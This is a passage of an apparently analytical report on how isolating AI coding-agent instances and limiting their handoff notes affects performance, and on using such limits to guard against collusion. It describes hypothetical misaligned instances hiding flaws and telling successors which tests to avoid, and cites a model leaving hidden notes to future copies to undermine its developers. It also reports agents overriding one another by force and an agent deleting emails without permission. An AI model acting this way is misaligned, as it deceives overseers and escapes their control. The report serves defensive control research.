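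Isolation has been studied more directly than the other measures. Developers already keep parallel agents apart so they don't interfere with one another, and several studies have compared isolated agents with agents that could communicate. But those studies were meant to produce better software, and none tested isolation as a defence against collusion.

### How separate work fails to fit together

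Isolated instances may do the same job twice. Two billing instances might each write a function that formats dates, and someone then has to find both and remove one. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) examines pull requests, the sets of changes that coding agents submit to a project. Of 6,945 pairs that were open at the same time and had nearly identical titles, 79.6% changed none of the same files. Some of these pairs may have been duplicated work that a check for overlapping files would miss, though similar titles don't prove duplication.

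Separate pieces of code may also be incompatible. Programs such as Git combine copies by comparing the lines that each instance changed. They report a conflict if two instances changed the same lines differently, but they do not check whether the combined program works. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of two correct changes that produce a faulty program when combined. In the version below, instance A makes the billing software faster by saving each price after the first lookup, and instance B adds a way to change many prices at once.

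```python
# Instance A
saved = {}

def price_of(plan):
    if plan not in saved:
        saved[plan] = database[plan]
    return saved[plan]

def set_price(plan, price):
    database[plan] = price
    saved.pop(plan, None)    # discard the saved price

# Instance B
def set_many(new_prices):
    database.update(new_prices)
```

Suppose the basic plan costs €100. A customer looks at it, so `price_of("basic")` reads 100 from the database and saves it. A manager then runs `set_many({"basic": 80})`, which changes the database but not the saved price. When the invoice code calls `price_of("basic")`, it gets 100, and the customer pays €20 too much.

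Both instances tested their work properly. A's tests changed prices with `set_price`, which discards the saved price. B's copy of the project had no saved prices, so every lookup went to the database and returned 80. Git reported no conflict because the instances edited different lines. B could have prevented the fault by adding one line, `saved.clear()`, but it didn't know that `saved` existed.

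Xia and Park's team reproduced this kind of failure with 12 functions from Django, a widely used web framework. A script renamed a function, gave it a new required argument or changed what it returned, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%). The researchers designed these tasks to clash, so the rate does not show how often isolation causes harm in practice. When they tested 417 pairs of real Django changes, only one of 834 runs failed because of the combination. This figure probably understates the risk of isolation, because people had already reviewed the original changes, which may have removed clashes, and the researchers had discarded pairs that conflicted line by line (about 36% of the candidates in one batch).

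### What two isolated agents lose

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in much more detail. Its benchmark, ParallACT, contains 155 pairs of coding tasks from 11 open-source projects. One task in each pair comes from an existing benchmark. The researchers or GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the other as a request that a different developer could plausibly make.

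In the 85 contradictory pairs, the two tasks call for incompatible edits to the same code, although a programmer who knew about both tasks could satisfy both. For example, one task tightens the rules for which variable names a function accepts, and the other adds an option to accept names containing dots, such as `foo.bar`. The obvious solution to each task rewrites the same few lines. In the 70 complementary pairs, each task depends on the other. One agent might make a security scanner recognise a type of network switch, while the other makes the scanner choose software labels based on the hardware it recognises. The labels are correct only if the agents agree on how the scanner records the hardware.

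The researchers kept a contradictory pair only if separate reference solutions failed when merged and a combined solution passed both sets of tests. They kept a complementary pair only if the two solutions passed the joint test together and neither passed it alone. Every pair therefore requires coordination, so the scores measure how well agents handle a clash but not how often clashes occur.

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 of the contradictory pairs and 35 of the complementary ones under several conditions. In the single-agent baseline, one agent had both requirements. In the isolated condition, two agents worked at the same time, each knowing only its own requirement and not that the other agent existed. Other pairs of agents knew that they had a peer, and some of these also had a message channel, either a shared file or private inboxes. Some pairs with a channel could use it freely, while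 others were told to stop at set points, announce their plans and read their partner's. In the "full briefing" condition, each agent had a channel and also knew its partner's requirement. The researchers merged the agents' work in three ways and counted a success if any of the merged versions passed.

| Condition | Contradictory: solved | Tokens | Complementary: solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
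| One agent, both requirements | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, aware, no channel | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Parallel, free messages, shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, set points, shared file | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, set points, inboxes | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
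| Parallel, full briefing | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

The token columns weight each kind of token by its price and compare the total with the single agent's. With so few tasks, one extra success adds two or three percentage points, so small differences between rows mean little. The drop from the single agent to the unaware pair is far too large to be due to chance on the contradictory tasks, and is probably not due to chance on the complementary ones. The drop also appeared when six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools attempted all 155 pairs. Their average success rate fell from 60% to 19% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones. *CooperBench* (2026) had earlier found that cooperating agents did much worse than one agent with the same total workload.

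The isolated agents could program well enough. When each could run the tests for its own contradictory task, 98% passed, but only 38% of the pairs worked after merging. In the variable-name example, one agent rewrote the function without the new option, and the other added the option to the old function. Each version passed its own tests, but no merge could pass both sets.

### Why messages helped so little

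An agent that knows a peer exists still doesn't know which function the peer is about to change. Knowing about the peer made no significant difference for Opus 4.8, and the average for open-weight models on contradictory tasks stayed at 19%.

A channel could supply that information. Let o be the success rate of one agent with both requirements, u the rate of the unaware pair, and m the rate of a pair with messages. The share of the loss that messages recovered is

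(m − u) / (o − u).

For Opus 4.8, free messages in a shared file recovered (20 − 16) / (62 − 16), or 9%, of the loss on contradictory tasks and 21% on complementary ones. The best arrangement, inboxes with set points, recovered 35% and 69%, respectively. For the open-weight models, free messages recovered about 12% and 68%. Messages therefore did little for contradictory tasks but sometimes recovered most of the loss when agents only had to agree on an interface.

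Agents often read their messages too late. Mediratta and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 agents usually sent a message before they began editing, but checked for replies mainly at the start and end of their work. About a third of messages went unread, and recipients read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. By the time an agent reads that an interface has changed, it may have built its whole solution on the old one.

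The agents' messages were mostly relevant. In 88% of conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents discussed the code that both had to change, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. Yet 61% of the runs with an agreement ended in a merge conflict, because the agents had agreed on a design and then both edited the function. Some pairs implemented the same design with different variable names or quotation marks, which is enough to cause a conflict in Git. In other pairs, each agent left the merging to its partner.

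Agents with a full briefing more often settled who would edit the disputed code. They assigned an owner in 85% of the contradictory conversations, and runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. Ownership may have been easier to settle on easier tasks, so this comparison doesn't prove that assigning an owner caused the higher success rate. In 15% of the conversations, one agent withdrew and the other did both tasks, which is effectively the same as using a single agent.

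### What a ban on messages costs today

A developer who bans messages can still tell the instances that others are at work, so the fairest comparison is between agents that know about each other, with and without a message channel. On contradictory tasks, Opus 4.8 scored between 6 points lower and 6 points higher with a channel, depending on the channel's form. On complementary tasks, it scored 3 to 17 points higher. For the open-weight models, a channel added an average of 4 to 9 points on contradictory tasks and 3 to 8 on complementary ones. Messages also raised Opus 4.8's token use on contradictory tasks by 25% to 96%.

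A ban on communication would therefore have lowered these agents' performance much less than the gap between the isolated pair and the single agent suggests. Most of that gap comes from having two agents work on contradictory tasks at the same time, and on those tasks most of it would have remained even if the agents had been allowed to talk.

Isolation will probably reduce performance more as agents get better at using a channel. With a full briefing, Opus 4.8 scored 30 points higher than aware agents without a channel on contradictory tasks and 23 points higher on complementary ones. No condition gave agents each other's requirements without letting them talk, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the conversation.

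Anthropic found that models differed in how they shared work when it had swarms of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but abandoned many conflicting changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes into the game, mainly because each agent kept almost entirely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged well while sharing files extensively. All the games were poor, even when merging went smoothly. A ban on communication would presumably hinder agents that already keep to their own files less than agents that work like Sonnet 5.

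### Taking turns and planning ahead

In ParallACT, having agents work one after the other recovered most of the loss without any messages. The second agent started from the first agent's finished code, and the pair solved 54% of contradictory tasks and 77% of complementary ones, using about as many tokens as the isolated pair. For the open-weight models, working in sequence did as well as giving one agent both requirements. Adding the edit history didn't help. Agents given it overwrote their predecessor's work in 30% of handoffs, up from 15%, apparently because they mistook that work for a failed attempt at their own task.

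Taking turns is slow because a dozen billing instances would spend most of the five days waiting. It also lets an instance leave a signal in the code for the next one. A developer could reserve turn-taking for the few tasks that conflict, such as two changes to the pricing function, and run everything else in parallel.

An orchestrator can also prevent some clashes by deciding in advance who edits what and in which order. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested this with an invoice field that one agent changed from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents` while another agent wrote code that added up invoices. With Opus 4.8, the combined code failed in all 15 runs without coordination, and in all 15 when the second agent received only a vague warning that a teammate might be editing a file. When a planner described the new field beforehand and merged the first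 agent's change before the second's, all 15 runs succeeded. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in three of five.

Muku was testing Muku's own tool. The plan combined several kinds of help, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. The experiment also assumed that the planner knew about the change before work began. In the billing project, the orchestrator might know on the first day that amounts will be in cents, but not that an instance will decide on the third day to save prices for faster lookup.

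A short notice can cover changes that nobody planned. In the Django experiment, Xia and colleagues used a template to describe the finished change, for example that one function name had replaced another. With the notice, 89 of 108 runs succeeded, compared with 3 without it. Ordinary software could produce some of these notices by comparing the old and new code, so the sender would not have to write anything. An instance could still encode a signal in the new function's name, but a name has much less room for one than a free message. The notice comes only after the change is complete, and by then the other instance may have written code that depends on the old version. Xia and colleagues did not test messages about work in progress.

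### Searching for software flaws

Instances writing code build on one another's work, but instances looking for security flaws can mostly work alone, because a flaw missed by one doesn't invalidate the others' findings. Anthropic compared two ways of organising such a search. In one, 45 agents chose where to look in 15 open-source projects, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. In the other, independent agents each searched an assigned section of code.

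With Mythos Preview, the agents with a forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about ten flaws per million tokens compared with three, but the independent agents had a much narrower search area because they had to concentrate on each project's core directories. About half of the forum group's findings lay outside those directories. If those findings are excluded, the forum group found roughly five flaws per million tokens, even if all its tokens are counted as spent on the core code. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on the core code.

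The experiment therefore gives little evidence that losing the forum would make a search of the same area much less efficient. The groups also differed in how long they ran and how freely they could choose where to look, so comparing their totals does not isolate the effect of communication. Agents with a forum built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this to matter more in future. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so a developer with enough computing power could benefit from using both methods.

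Instances of one model tend to make the same choices, so isolated agents that are free to search anywhere might all begin with the same files. A developer can avoid this without any messages between the agents by assigning each one a different section.

### Agents with conflicting instructions

Isolated instances may not realise that their instructions conflict. This happened when Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program into different languages. Each agent had its own machine, but the program ran on a fourth that all three could change. Anthropic ran the four-hour experiment 120 times with each model and recorded whether the conflict ended in a truce, by force, because all but one agent gave up, or not at all.

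Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. In some of the Mythos runs, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and may take forceful action sooner.

Agents in every run could leave one another notes. Anthropic did not compare these runs with runs where agents could not communicate, so the experiment does not show how many conflicts the notes resolved. Anthropic also did not test whether telling the agents about one another at the start would have prevented the fighting, though this seems plausible because the fighting began with a misunderstanding.

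Separate copies of the program would have kept the agents from undoing one another's work. But the developer would then have received three versions in three languages, and no agent would have had any reason to question its instructions. In many of the truces, the agents asked a person to step in. A billing team that bans messages between instances could still let each instance report conflicts to a human supervisor, without letting the instances negotiate privately.

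### Which tasks tolerate isolation

Xia and colleagues describe isolation as harmless for independent tasks but dangerous when one change depends on something another is altering. Developers seem to agree. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports interviews with 14 people who run coding agents in parallel, 11 of whom divided their projects so that the agents would not touch one another's work.

Separate tests are a useful sign that part of a project can stand alone. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that could delegate to subagents. On NL2Repo, a benchmark that tests each module separately, the main agent and its subagents passed 47.2% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 16.9% for the single agent. On ProgramBench, which tests the whole program, the team had no early lead because nothing worked until the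 main agent had connected the modules. The subagents were not isolated, since they shared files and reported to the main agent. Isolated agents would probably find it harder to connect the modules.

A main agent also built an interpreter for the programming language Lua by writing the core itself and giving each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Some libraries were better than the single agent's, but the program as a whole was worse. It failed 76 tests that the single agent's version passed, and 69 of these needed a way for two of the libraries to call back into the core. No agent was responsible for that connection. Even with shared files, nobody noticed the gap in time, and isolated agents would have been less likely to notice it.

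For closely connected work, the developer may do better to use one instance than to isolate several. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, subagents raised scores on randomly chosen tasks by only 1 to 5 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Li and colleagues found that subagents could hurt performance on small repairs to existing code, where Claude Code solved 83% of tasks without them and 59% with them. On the larger NL2Repo tasks, subagents raised Codex's success rate from 34.6% to 57.7% but lowered Kimi Code's from 57.7% to 46.2%, so dividing the work doesn't always help on long tasks either.

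The same pattern appears outside programming. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, independent agents scored 70% lower than a single agent. On financial analysis, which is easier to divide, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. The coordinator also caught many mistakes. By the researchers' measure, errors multiplied 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator.

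In the billing project, isolated instances could safely write separate export formats, translate the help pages or search assigned modules for flaws. They should not change the database layout, the pricing function or how the software stores currency at the same time. The developer could settle those shared parts first, then isolate the instances for the remaining work and test the combined program often. A test that changes prices in bulk after a customer has looked them up would catch the €20 fault before it reached an invoice.

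Clashes over files may be fairly uncommon. Subramanian and colleagues examined 577,045 pairs of agents' pull requests that were open at the same time and found that only 7.38% changed a common file. But pull requests that change different files can still conflict. In a smaller sample, chosen to include many pairs from different agents, 79 of 167 merge conflicts involved pull requests with no changed file in common. These conflicts came mostly from older changes that one copy of the project contained and the other lacked. The researchers were able to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting version, and all 48 then merged cleanly. A developer who isolates instances should therefore start them all from the same version of the code.

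## Limiting what one instance passes to its successor

Isolation separates instances that work at the same time, but an instance can also influence its successor. The billing project needs a handoff every few hours, and each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", according to an Anthropic post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem*.

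Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes one way to leave notes for later sessions, a persistent folder where Claude can create, read, change and delete files. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that engineers began resetting contexts because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, but that such workarounds can become outdated as models improve. Future models may therefore need fewer resets.

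Notes also let instances coordinate over time. A misaligned instance that has planted a flaw in the rounding code could tell its successor where the flaw is and which tests to avoid. The two never run at the same time, so a developer who watched only live messages would miss the exchange. Kellogg (2025) quotes a passage from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, which reports that in testing the model tried to leave hidden notes to future instances of itself to undermine its developers' intentions, though the attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

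A developer could wipe an instance's memory at each handoff, so that the successor starts with only the project files. Less drastically, the developer could allow a short note, or have a separate model rewrite each note, which could distort it like any other paraphrased message. The studies below measured ordinary handoffs and did not test these restrictions as a defence against collusion.

### Starting again from the files

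In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) came closest to measuring how much a wiped memory hinders a successor. They interrupted a Qwen coding agent during 75 software repairs, at up to three points in each: after its first change to the code, first test result, and first change following a failed test. A successor took over each of the resulting 181 unfinished projects four times, always with the files and the original task. It had nothing else in one run, and in the other three it also had the predecessor's complete log, a free-form summary, or notes with set fields.

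A Qwen successor took a median of 99 events (actions or tool responses) with only the files, 41 with the complete log, and about 54 with either kind of notes. The share of tasks it solved changed less, from 46.4% with only the files to about 51% with notes and 52.5% with the log. Devstral, another successor model, improved more, from 34.3% with only the files to 49.2% with the log. For two of the three successor models, the improvement in solved tasks from notes could have been due to chance.

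Longer projects could well lose more. In 61 of the 181 cases, the code already worked when the successor arrived, so the successor only had to avoid breaking it. Successors without a record had the most trouble when they took over after a failed test, because the files did not show what had failed or why the code had since changed. After a failed test, Qwen successors took a median of 122 events and Devstral successors took 191. A record of the earlier work raised success rates there by up to 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral.

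*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) found that agents with shortened contexts could complete about as many tasks but spend much more effort looking up information they had lost. A developer who checks only the finished software may not notice this extra effort. The same shortening caused no surge in lookups in a second test environment, so the extra effort depends on whether the agent still needs the lost information.

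### Fifty-six worlds with hidden rules

A successor can reread code, but some knowledge is not in any file. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied such knowledge with 56 small text-based programs called worlds. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, two of which show how to set the dials. The first button starts a timed operation and the second completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one other move in between. If three moves pass without a correct completion, everything stops.

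The agent knows neither the rules nor the goal. It plays until it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that stops everything. Liu calls each attempt a life and scores it from 0 to 5. The rules of every world fit in a 300-character note. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with such a note, written by the world's designer, and in 0.6% without it. A low score therefore mostly reflects missing knowledge rather than an inability to use it.

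Liu then compared two ways of learning the rules. In the first, one agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the second, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, based on the note it had inherited and its own life. The layout and starting values changed with every life, so a correct rule would still help the next agent but a list of winning moves would not.

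The table gives average scores. The two middle columns cover lives five to eight, and the last column is the share of the single agent's gain that was not passed on through the notes. This share is (M − R) / (M − S), where S is the score with no information, R is the chain's score, and M is the score of the agent with its full history.

| Model | No information | Chain of notes | Full history | Gain lost |
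|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% |

For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life. For the other two, it only matched the single agent's second or third life.

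The chain differs from the single agent in three ways. Each life has a new agent, each agent has only 300 characters about the past, and each note builds on the previous note. Liu separated these effects with two more chains. In one, every new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives, meaning every screen and action. In the other, the new agent still received 300 characters, but whoever wrote the note could first read the complete record. If F is the score of the chain with full records and C the score of the chain whose writers could read them, then

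M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

The first term is the cost of changing agents, the second the cost of compressing the record once, and the third the cost of writing each note from the last one. On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, M was 4.24, F 4.29, C 3.47 and R 1.65, so the total loss of 2.59 points breaks down as

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82.

Changing agents caused no loss in itself. Successors with the full record did as well as the agent that had been present throughout, and with GPT-6 Astra they did slightly better. Letting the writer read the record recovered 1.82 of the 2.59 points, or 70%, without lengthening the note. GPT-6 Astra recovered 82%, but GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40% because it was worse at summarising a full record. This remedy looks best in the worlds with the largest losses. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of 0.64 points, or about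 61%.

### Why summaries of summaries lose so much

Liu's explanation is that agents record conclusions in their notes, but a rule that takes several lives to work out starts as scattered observations. The writer does not know which of them matter and leaves most of them out, so the next agent has nothing to compare its own observations with.

Suppose the billing software's nightly import fails on Monday, Wednesday and Thursday, each time with a different instance on duty. Every failing file contains a refund dated earlier than its invoice. The first instance sees one bad file with dozens of unusual features, reruns the import with a fresh file, and writes in its notes, "import occasionally fails, rerun it". Wednesday's instance reads this, has the same experience and passes on the same advice. By Thursday, anyone comparing the three files would probably spot the refunds, but the notes don't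 mention which files failed.

In Liu's experiment, a chain of notes by GPT-6.1 Sol preserved correct rules much more reliably than it added missing ones. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time. When a rule was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time. On a set of mostly difficult worlds, the chain's later notes stated 24% of the rules correctly, compared with 47% when the writer could read the full record.

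Giving the note's writer better instructions barely helped. On the ten hardest-hit worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's chain scored 1.65 with the ordinary request, 1.98 when each agent had to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when each had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Lengthening the notes to 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because they had room for raw observations. Doubling the length to 3,000 characters brought no further gain.

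A more capable model will not necessarily avoid the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 points in worlds that the single agent had solved within two lives, but 1.01 points in those it solved after its fourth life or never. Weaker models lost more in worlds the strongest models found easy. Agents therefore lose most on problems they can only just solve, and developers are likely to give better models harder problems.

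When an ordinary agent's context fills up, the agent usually summarises everything in it, including the previous summary, and continues from the result (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026, *RECAP*). Jiang et al. trained a small model to do this better by rewarding summaries that kept its next actions close to what they would have been with the full history. On a search benchmark, the model scored 62.8% with summaries, compared with 58.2% after standard training and 63.8% for a model trained to work without summaries. On software repairs, the new method closed about half of the corresponding gap. The same training could also teach a misaligned model to preserve its plans, because it rewards continuity whatever the model is trying to do.

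Liu does not claim that the losses would be as large in real software work. The note was the only link between agents in the worlds, but a billing instance also inherits working code, tests and comments. The billing team would probably lose little on routine programming and much more on faults that take several sessions to diagnose.

### What a note should contain

A structured handoff can help when the predecessor already knows the relevant facts. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave six models another agent's unfinished work. In 739 invented tasks, a receiving model had to continue a conversation, a series of orders or a coding report without contradicting earlier decisions or repeating finished steps. A separate model prepared a structured state listing the relevant facts, commitments, finished actions and remaining work. The table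 shows GPT-5.4's results with this and other kinds of context. The first three kinds listed had the same token limit.

| What the receiver was given | Requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| The most recent messages | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| A summary in prose | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| A structured state | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| The full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| The correct current state | 98.3% | 85.3% |

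The comparison is slightly biased toward the structured state because some prose summaries exceeded the limit and lost their endings, and because, for coding reports, the model that prepared the structured state also knew which fields the report needed. In the 429 tasks without these problems, the structured state still led by 3.0 points. The result also depended on the receiving model and the scoring. Kimi K2 met fewer requirements with a structured state than with recent messages. When Li and colleagues also required a correct order status in one part of the answer, five of the six models completed fewer tasks with the structured state, although four of those five drops could have been due to chance.

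The last two rows of the table show that even with a complete history, the receiver still has to work out what is now true, and GPT-5.4 often got some detail wrong. In 2 of 114 runs, a model had the right information but still acted wrongly, repeating an address change that its notes clearly listed as done.

A second set of 300 tasks tested whether receivers could find the code relevant to a reported fault. All six receivers did better with a structured state. It kept 93% of the relevant file locations the predecessor had come across, while the most recent messages kept 13%. A billing note should therefore list the files an instance has inspected, even if it has since moved on to others.

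These results are consistent with Liu's finding that structured notes barely helped. A list of finished steps and file names preserves what the predecessor has established, but it can't supply a rule that nobody has worked out.

Notes should also include a way to check their conclusions. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that a memory with a wrong conclusion and no supporting work can be worse than an empty one, because models confidently repeat the wrong answer instead of declining to answer. If a billing note gives only the total of unpaid invoices, a successor who learns that one invoice was counted twice may be unable to correct the total. With the database query that produced the total, the successor can recalculate it. If the length limit leaves room for only one of the two, the query is the better choice.

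### Lost instructions and repeated work

Summaries can also drop restrictions that people have placed on an agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to delete nothing until told. It obeyed in all 100 sessions with its full context available. After a model had summarised the context, the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction. Across a much larger set of tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions.

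A short note between billing instances could omit the developer's order to leave the live customer database alone. The successor might then break the rule by accident, and the developer could mistake this for misalignment. Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of such instructions by having a separate program extract them and attach them to every summary. The billing developer already knows the rules and could attach them word for word to each handoff without giving the instances extra room for a hidden message.

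Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a model to carry out long tasks through a computer's command line. In one training run, the requested summary length did not fit the space available, and 98.3% of attempts to produce a full summary failed. The software then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had already completed, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs reached their time limit.

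This was an accident with no controlled comparison, so other changes during training may have contributed to the extra turns. Yang and colleagues warn that longer runs can also reflect useful work. But a developer who limits the length of notes could cause the same failure without noticing, since in this case the agents kept working and the training run kept producing results. The developer should at least count the notes that exceed the limit and check what the software does with them.

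### Evidence that can return

A short summary does less harm if the agent can retrieve the original evidence. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the summary and the evidence separately. At each step, the model receives a compact list of constraints, facts, hypotheses and tasks. Software records every action and its result in an archive that allows additions but no changes. Entries in the list include the numbers of the records that support them.

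In one example, an agent sees evidence at step 6 that a configuration causes a fault. It changes the system and marks the task as finished, and the evidence drops out of its context. When a test fails at step 24, the software brings back the record from step 6, so the agent can reconsider its diagnosis instead of relying on its own summary.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with a DeepSeek model on 150 software repairs, running each three times. The model solved 86.9% when the software could bring back evidence behind finished tasks, and 80.0% when it could bring back only evidence linked to current facts and unfinished tasks, with about the same number of tokens. A keyword search of the archive reached 83.3%, so a developer could get part of the benefit without tracking the links. The retrieved records were about 18 steps old on average, so a window of recent messages would have missed many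 of them.

The same model solved only 68.0% of the repairs when its prompt contained the entire history, and it used about eight times as many tokens. Agents in Liu's experiment did best with the full record, but probably because their records were shorter. Those records covered at most seven earlier lives of no more than 60 moves each, while a software repair can fill a context with code and test output. On a benchmark of everyday app tasks, full histories came within 2.5 points of the new system. A five-day project is more like the repairs, so the billing developer should store everything but show each instance only a small part.

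The experiment only followed single agents through their own work. However, Liu found that a new agent can use a record as well as the agent that produced it, which suggests that the method would also work between instances.

### One record for successors and overseers

Wiping the memory adds more work than any of the other restrictions. If each of the dozen billing instances hands over every four hours, day and night, there will be 29 handoffs for each line of work, or 348 in total. In KC and Budathoki's tests with Qwen, starting from the files alone took 58 more events than starting with the full log. At that rate, the team would need about 20,000 extra events to rediscover what earlier instances knew. With notes, the difference would be 12 to 14 events per handoff, or fewer than 5,000 in total. The per-handoff figures are differences between medians on much shorter tasks, so the totals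 are only rough estimates.

Liu's results suggest that limiting the note's length does less harm than limiting what its writer can read. Most of the damage occurs because the writer has seen only the previous note. A developer could therefore keep notes very short, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and still avoid much of this damage by giving the writer the full record. Having a separate model rewrite the note would not have this benefit unless that model could read the record too.

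The developer could even have a trusted model read the record and write every note, so that no untrusted instance writes directly to its successor. Like a trusted rewriter, this model might be weaker than the instances it serves, and GPT-5.6 Terra's results suggest that a weaker writer would recover less.

A complete record could also help the people who oversee the project. If an instance writes in a note that every import test has passed, an overseer can check the note against the stored test results. Developers already use logs for both purposes. Seven people interviewed for *ParallelPilot* kept files of decisions and outcomes, which they checked themselves and later gave to the next session. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) predicts that human-readable memory will remain valuable because people can inspect and edit it. In a team of untrusted instances, only the notes should be editable,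 since an instance that could change the record could remove the evidence against itself.

None of these studies tested collusion, so it is an inference that a shared record would both reduce the burden on honest teams and make collusion harder. The record also creates a risk, because it contains commands and file names that the instances chose, and a misaligned instance could hide a signal in them for any successor allowed to read them. The developer could give the whole record to overseers and the trusted writer, and let successors retrieve only material that the instances did not write, such as the test server's output. Private reasoning could also stay with the overseers. Neither Liu's records nor Zheng and colleagues' archive contained the agents' reasoning, and the agents that relied on them still did well.

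## What the restrictions prevent

Limits on contact between instances can keep honest instances from copying one another's mistakes and make it harder for misaligned instances to work together. The first benefit doesn't depend on the model's intentions, so it makes up for some of the lost coordination even if no instance would ever have colluded.

### Working alone before comparing

Suppose the billing team needs a faster way to search old invoices. Three instances could each design one alone, and the orchestrator could test all three and keep the best. If the instances read one another's drafts first, they might all improve the same design, and the orchestrator would be testing versions of one idea instead of three different ideas.

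In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) use the title phrase for this loss of variety. They tested teams of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through 100 cities, and a program scored each answer. In one arrangement, Gemini proposed a solution, reviewed it and revised it. On two problems where almost any answer earns some points, the first round of criticism made the solution worse in 17 of 30 runs. Both were mathematical problems with a numerical score, although the paper's conference abstract calls such tasks open-ended. Ann and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for open-ended writing or planning.

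Criticism helped much more on two problems with clear rules. In one, Gemini had to choose the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. In the other, it had to find a large set of numbers between 1 and 100 in which no three were evenly spaced. When Gemini made eight attempts and kept the best, it never produced a valid answer in 15 runs of either problem. With criticism, 47% of its answers were valid on the first problem and 73% on the second. A reviewer who can point to a broken rule gives the writer something definite to repair. In the billing project, a failed rounding test is that kind of criticism, unlike a remark that the search code could be more elegant.

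Three ways of exchanging full solutions lowered average scores, compared with working independently, when the agents ran on different models, but slightly raised them when all the agents ran on one model. Copies of one model start with similar ideas, so they have less variety to lose. The evidence that communication makes solutions converge is also uneven. The average distance between solutions was 0.315 when different models worked independently and 0.229 after a model had merged their proposals, but it was still 0.312 in teams that debated. These results give the billing team a reason to have instances draft alone before they compare designs, but only a weak reason to keep them apart afterwards.

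### Copies that choose alike

Separating copies of a model does not make them think differently. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction, without suggesting a subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, each agent in a swarm had to create something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Those agents could talk to one another, but the ones with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

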